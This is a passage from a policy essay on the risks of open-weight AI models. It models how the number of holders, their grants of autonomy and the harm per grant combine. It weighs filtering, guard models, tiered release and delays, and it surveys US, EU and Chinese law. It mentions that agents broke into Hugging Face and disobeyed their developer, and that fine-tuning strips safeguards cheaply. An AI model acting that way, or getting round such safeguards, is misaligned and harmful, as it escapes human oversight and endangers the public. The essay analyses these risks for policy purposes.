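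Amodei answered three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He doubted that the proposed ban would improve security much, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also fears, to a lesser degree, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have bad goals. He thinks open weights may make these lesser dangers worse. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

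Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants testing to answer such questions, but tests before release measure only what a model can do, not how quickly hospitals will update their software or governments will distribute vaccines.

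Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while many of the signatories sell the chips, servers and software that people use with open models. This is a reason to check both sides' claims, but it isn't enough to dismiss them.

People with no financial stake in the debate share the letter's worry about a few powerful providers. Kapoor and colleagues say that developers of closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable for systems that society increasingly depends on. They add that when everyone uses the same technology, one flaw affects everyone, as with the serious flaws researchers found in processors used worldwide. Alexander fears a future in which people may use AI only as a company permits, and compares the choice to being free yeomen or "corporate serfs". Dickson worries that a small circle of billionaires could make its power permanent.

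Open release only partly solves the problem. Tse and colleagues note that much of the world's software can also end up being built on a few open models. Flaws in those models then spread just as widely.

Still, a world without open models would also have risks. Suppose careless and malicious holders of open models together create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, and each of five leading companies creates another 0.5%, through accidents or abuse of power. The total is about 3.5%. Ending open release would remove the 1% from open models. But if less outside scrutiny and less competition raised each company's risk to 0.7%, the total would still be about 3.5%.

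### What each side has to show

The weakest actor can determine the outcome if even one route to catastrophe stays open to an ordinary holder's agent. A route could stay open because defenders would have to stop every attempt, or because the defence takes longer to put in place than the lag allows. Proponents therefore need to name the route and estimate how long each step of the defence would take. Biology is their best candidate, though an agent would need people or equipment to do the laboratory work. Hacking is a weaker candidate for a lasting catastrophe, because people can patch software and restore it from backups.

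Those who trust stronger actors to prevent a catastrophe need to consider every route that could lead to one, and success in defending Firefox doesn't help much against biological viruses. Alexander relies on early warnings, but he also has to explain how a government would deal with copies that people already have. Kokotajlo relies on superintelligent defenders, which would have to arrive in time and obey the right people. They might not obey, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't obey OpenAI.

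Even if the weakest actor determines the risk from open models, that would not settle whether to release them. Opponents of release would still have to show that the total risk is lower when only a few companies have such models. Supporters who cite the danger of concentrated power would have to show that open weights reduce that danger even though most people can't afford the hardware to run the best open models.

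## Which measures would change the result?

Some proposed measures would reduce the number of holders (N), some would make each holder less likely to give a model full autonomy (p), and some would make catastrophe less likely if a holder does (h). They also differ in whom they bind. A rule that only cooperative people follow may reduce the number of careful holders without reducing the number of careless ones.

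Suppose a million people hold a model, each has a one in 10,000 chance of granting it full autonomy in a given year, and each grant has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The table shows the effect of cutting each number by 90%.

| What changes | Expected grants per year | Chance of at least one grant | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | practically 100% | 1% |
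| N falls by 90% | 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| p falls by 90% | 10 | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| h falls by 90% | 100 | practically 100% | 0.1% |
| All three fall by 90% | 1 | 63% | 0.001% |

A 90% cut in N prevents 90 of the 100 grants, and it reduces the risk of catastrophe by as much as a 90% cut in h would. A person who thinks only about the first grant will see no benefit, because somebody will almost certainly still make one.

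This works only while the total risk is small. If h were one in ten, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten a year. Cutting any one of the three numbers by 90% would bring that down to one, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would still be 63%.

The table also assumes that a cut in N removes careful and careless holders in equal proportion. Suppose instead that 1% of holders make 90% of the grants, and that an access rule keeps out nine tenths of the others but none of that 1%. The number of holders then falls by 89%, but the number of grants falls by only 9%.

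### Fewer copies

The surest way to reduce N is not to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model because its risk is acceptable even after other people have modified it. A yellow-zone model should have a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should not be released until the developer has reassessed it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on other people's defences.

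Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, so an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in one that anyone can download. A company that hosts a model can reduce some of the risk by screening customers and watching for abuse. The developer of an open model can't exclude anyone, so it has to judge the model by the most a well-resourced team could make it do with further training. The gap between a model with and without its safeguards also tends to widen as models get larger.

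These thresholds could rise. Tse and colleagues raise the possibility that outsiders who study an open model may find threats its developer missed, and that this work might eventually justify a higher threshold. The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defenses have improved enough.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a tiered system with options between publishing a model and withholding it. Developers would open a model only as far as they could show that doing so was safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares its medical data.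 Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights.

Leaks are the main weakness of sharing weights with approved users. If 1,000 researchers have the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them or losing them to a thief, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. With 50 researchers, it is 5%. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it doesn't suit research that needs the weights themselves.

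Some engineers hope to give people only part of a model, in a split deployment where the user's machine runs that part and the developer's server runs the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that an attacker might be able to reconstruct the hidden part, and that nobody yet knows how the effort required grows with the model's size. Splitting a model also slows it down. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

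All these restrictions work on even the least careful user, who can't download an unpublished model, but they don't stop the least careful developer from publishing one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that one of Meta's models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", but another company can publish a similar model. In a 2025 example from the Centre for Future Generations, Anthropic flagged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. After an update that May, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing them.

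### Fewer grants from each holder

Scaffold makers could lower p by changing the default settings. An agent might stop when its owner hasn't checked on it for a week, or need permission to spend more than $200 a day. The lens trader's agent would then have stopped while its owner was on holiday. Defaults like these guard against grants made through inattention, which are probably the majority. They wouldn't stop someone who wants an independent agent and can delete a line of code.

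The evidence on defaults is indirect and mixed. Most new users of Claude Code leave approvals on, but experienced users do so less often. Many people have opened Ollama to the internet despite its safer default. A good default probably delays some grants of autonomy and prevents others, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

Developers can also publish a guard model, a second model that screens requests and answers for danger. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can trivially switch it off, but they still recommend it because it prevents some accidents and deters unsophisticated users. Licences that forbid dangerous uses are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military projects although the licence prohibited this.

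Checks by other companies are harder to avoid. Tse and colleagues regard the websites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main places left to check customers' identities and monitor use once the developer has lost control. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article that opposes export controls, likewise argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The size of the best open models makes such checks easier. K3 needs eight top chips, which few people own, so most people who want to run it must rent them, and a cloud company could ask large customers who is supervising their agents.

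A bank could do something similar by freezing an agent's account unless the owner confirms every week that somebody is still in charge. If the trader forgot, the agent would run out of money. But an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank, and one on its owner's hardware doesn't need a cloud company. These checks would mostly affect ordinary businesses and hobbyists who rent their hardware. They could also affect a well-funded but careless organisation, which matters more because its agents could do more damage.

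*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that Hugging Face and other sites that distribute models can struggle to find those that break their rules among the huge number they host. Researchers are developing watermarks and other ways to work out which original model a modified copy came from. These methods can help investigators after an incident and might deter people who fear being traced, but a skilled person can defeat them.

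### Less harm from each grant

A developer can keep a model from revealing dangerous knowledge by removing hazardous material from its training data. Even the least careful holder would then have to teach the model the missing material. According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies found that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers tried to make safe after training, and do as well on unrelated tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a filter that used less than 1% as much computing as training the model did, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

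Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. OpenAI researchers tried a filter on gpt-oss, but it was ineffective. It's unclear how to filter out hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An unsupervised agent with a web browser can look for such papers itself. An agent that doesn't already know the field may search less well, as human beginners do, but they note that nobody has tested this directly in large models. Filtering out biology also does nothing to stop an agent from committing fraud.

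Other researchers try to build safeguards that survive later training. In attacks by outside teams, even the best have lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Filtered models have withstood thousands of steps, but running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be harder to get.

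Safeguards like these stop people who won't spend an evening removing them, at least until someone uploads a version without them. Before releasing a model, developers could attack its safeguards to find out how long they last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test at the time of publication.

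Protecting the likely targets doesn't depend on the holder's cooperation, so it works against both careless and malicious people. It also works against agents that run on closed or leaked models. Tse and colleagues suggest better security software and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The Centre for Future Generations adds closer oversight of laboratory equipment, and national teams that track incidents involving AI and practise responding to them. Some of these defences can fail if even one participant doesn't comply. If 19 of 20 DNA suppliers check their orders, an agent that writes to all 20 can still buy from the one that doesn't.

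Delaying the release of a model's weights lowers h by giving defenders time. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it had selected security partners test the model first, then offered it to customers as a service, and published the weights last. Just as many people end up with the model, but fewer targets are vulnerable by then. If owners again fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every three months, a six-month delay leaves a quarter of them exposed. But if a rival publishes an equally capable model after one month, 79% are still exposed. Since open models are only months behind closed ones, one company's delay gives defenders little extra time unless its rivals wait too.

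### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no US federal law specifically governs the publication of model weights, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages publication. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework officials completed in August covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its terms are known mainly from the press. Forkast reports that officials have indicated the exemption could change as technology advances.

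The government has acted more forcefully against a closed developer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June order in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide until July. No similar order could withdraw weights that are already on people's computers.

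California's transparency law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not their models are open. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York amended its law, the RAISE Act, to bring it closer to California's, and gave developers a year to prepare. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union has the most demanding rules that apply to open release. Its AI Act allows developers to publish weights and exempts most open models from some paperwork. But if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, even if the weights are open. A company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks takes on a developer's duties for the new version. Since August 2026, the European Commission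 has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice recognises that nobody can fully monitor an open model and emphasises precautions before release.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, apply to open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same speech.

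China may adopt stricter rules. On October 16 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would also cover running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an interface. That could encourage Chinese companies to offer foreigners a service instead of the weights.

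The list was still a draft in late October, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was proposed, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

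### Objections to restrictions

Verified access and sandboxes cost money to run. The Centre for Future Generations accepts this but says companies committed to openness should be prepared to pay for doing it safely. That is fair to ask of Meta or Alibaba, but a university group that publishes a model may have no budget to check users' credentials. Applying the requirement only to the most capable models would spare most such groups, because they can rarely afford to train models that capable.

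Privacy is a harder problem. An article in Just Security argues that making developers verify everyone who downloads a model would destroy the core of open access, while doing little about misuse at home. It would also create a list of people interested in AI, which some governments might abuse. Checking only people who rent large amounts of computing power would affect far fewer people, and cloud companies already know who is paying. They could check the customer's identity and the supervision of the model without reading private data, such as a hospital's patient records. But limiting the check this way would make it easier for customers to lie.

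Any national rule also applies only within that country's jurisdiction. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that broad export controls may drive developers to more permissive countries and make it harder to see where models go. Another article there argues that control isn't futile, because an American ban would reach Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies. It expects outlawed models to survive on the dark web, where ordinary businesses would find them unattractive. It concedes that the ban would not reach companies and customers outside American jurisdiction.

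Both articles are probably right, but about different people. A ban would deter the lens trader, who wants a convenient model and doesn't want to break the law. Someone determined to set an agent free would look for a copy abroad. The ban would prevent many grants of autonomy, including most of the thoughtless ones, but could miss the most dangerous.

American law may also limit such bans. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

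Restrictions also take useful models away from people who would never misuse them. Another article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't rely on closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, and the number of holders might hardly change. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. Careless people would tend to choose a safer model if it were also the most convenient, but anyone who wanted a dangerous one could still get it elsewhere.

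The tiered proposal would keep most of the benefits, because most models would remain open. But the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that models may eventually become too capable to release openly in any safe way, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It thinks withholding such models may still be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree on it.
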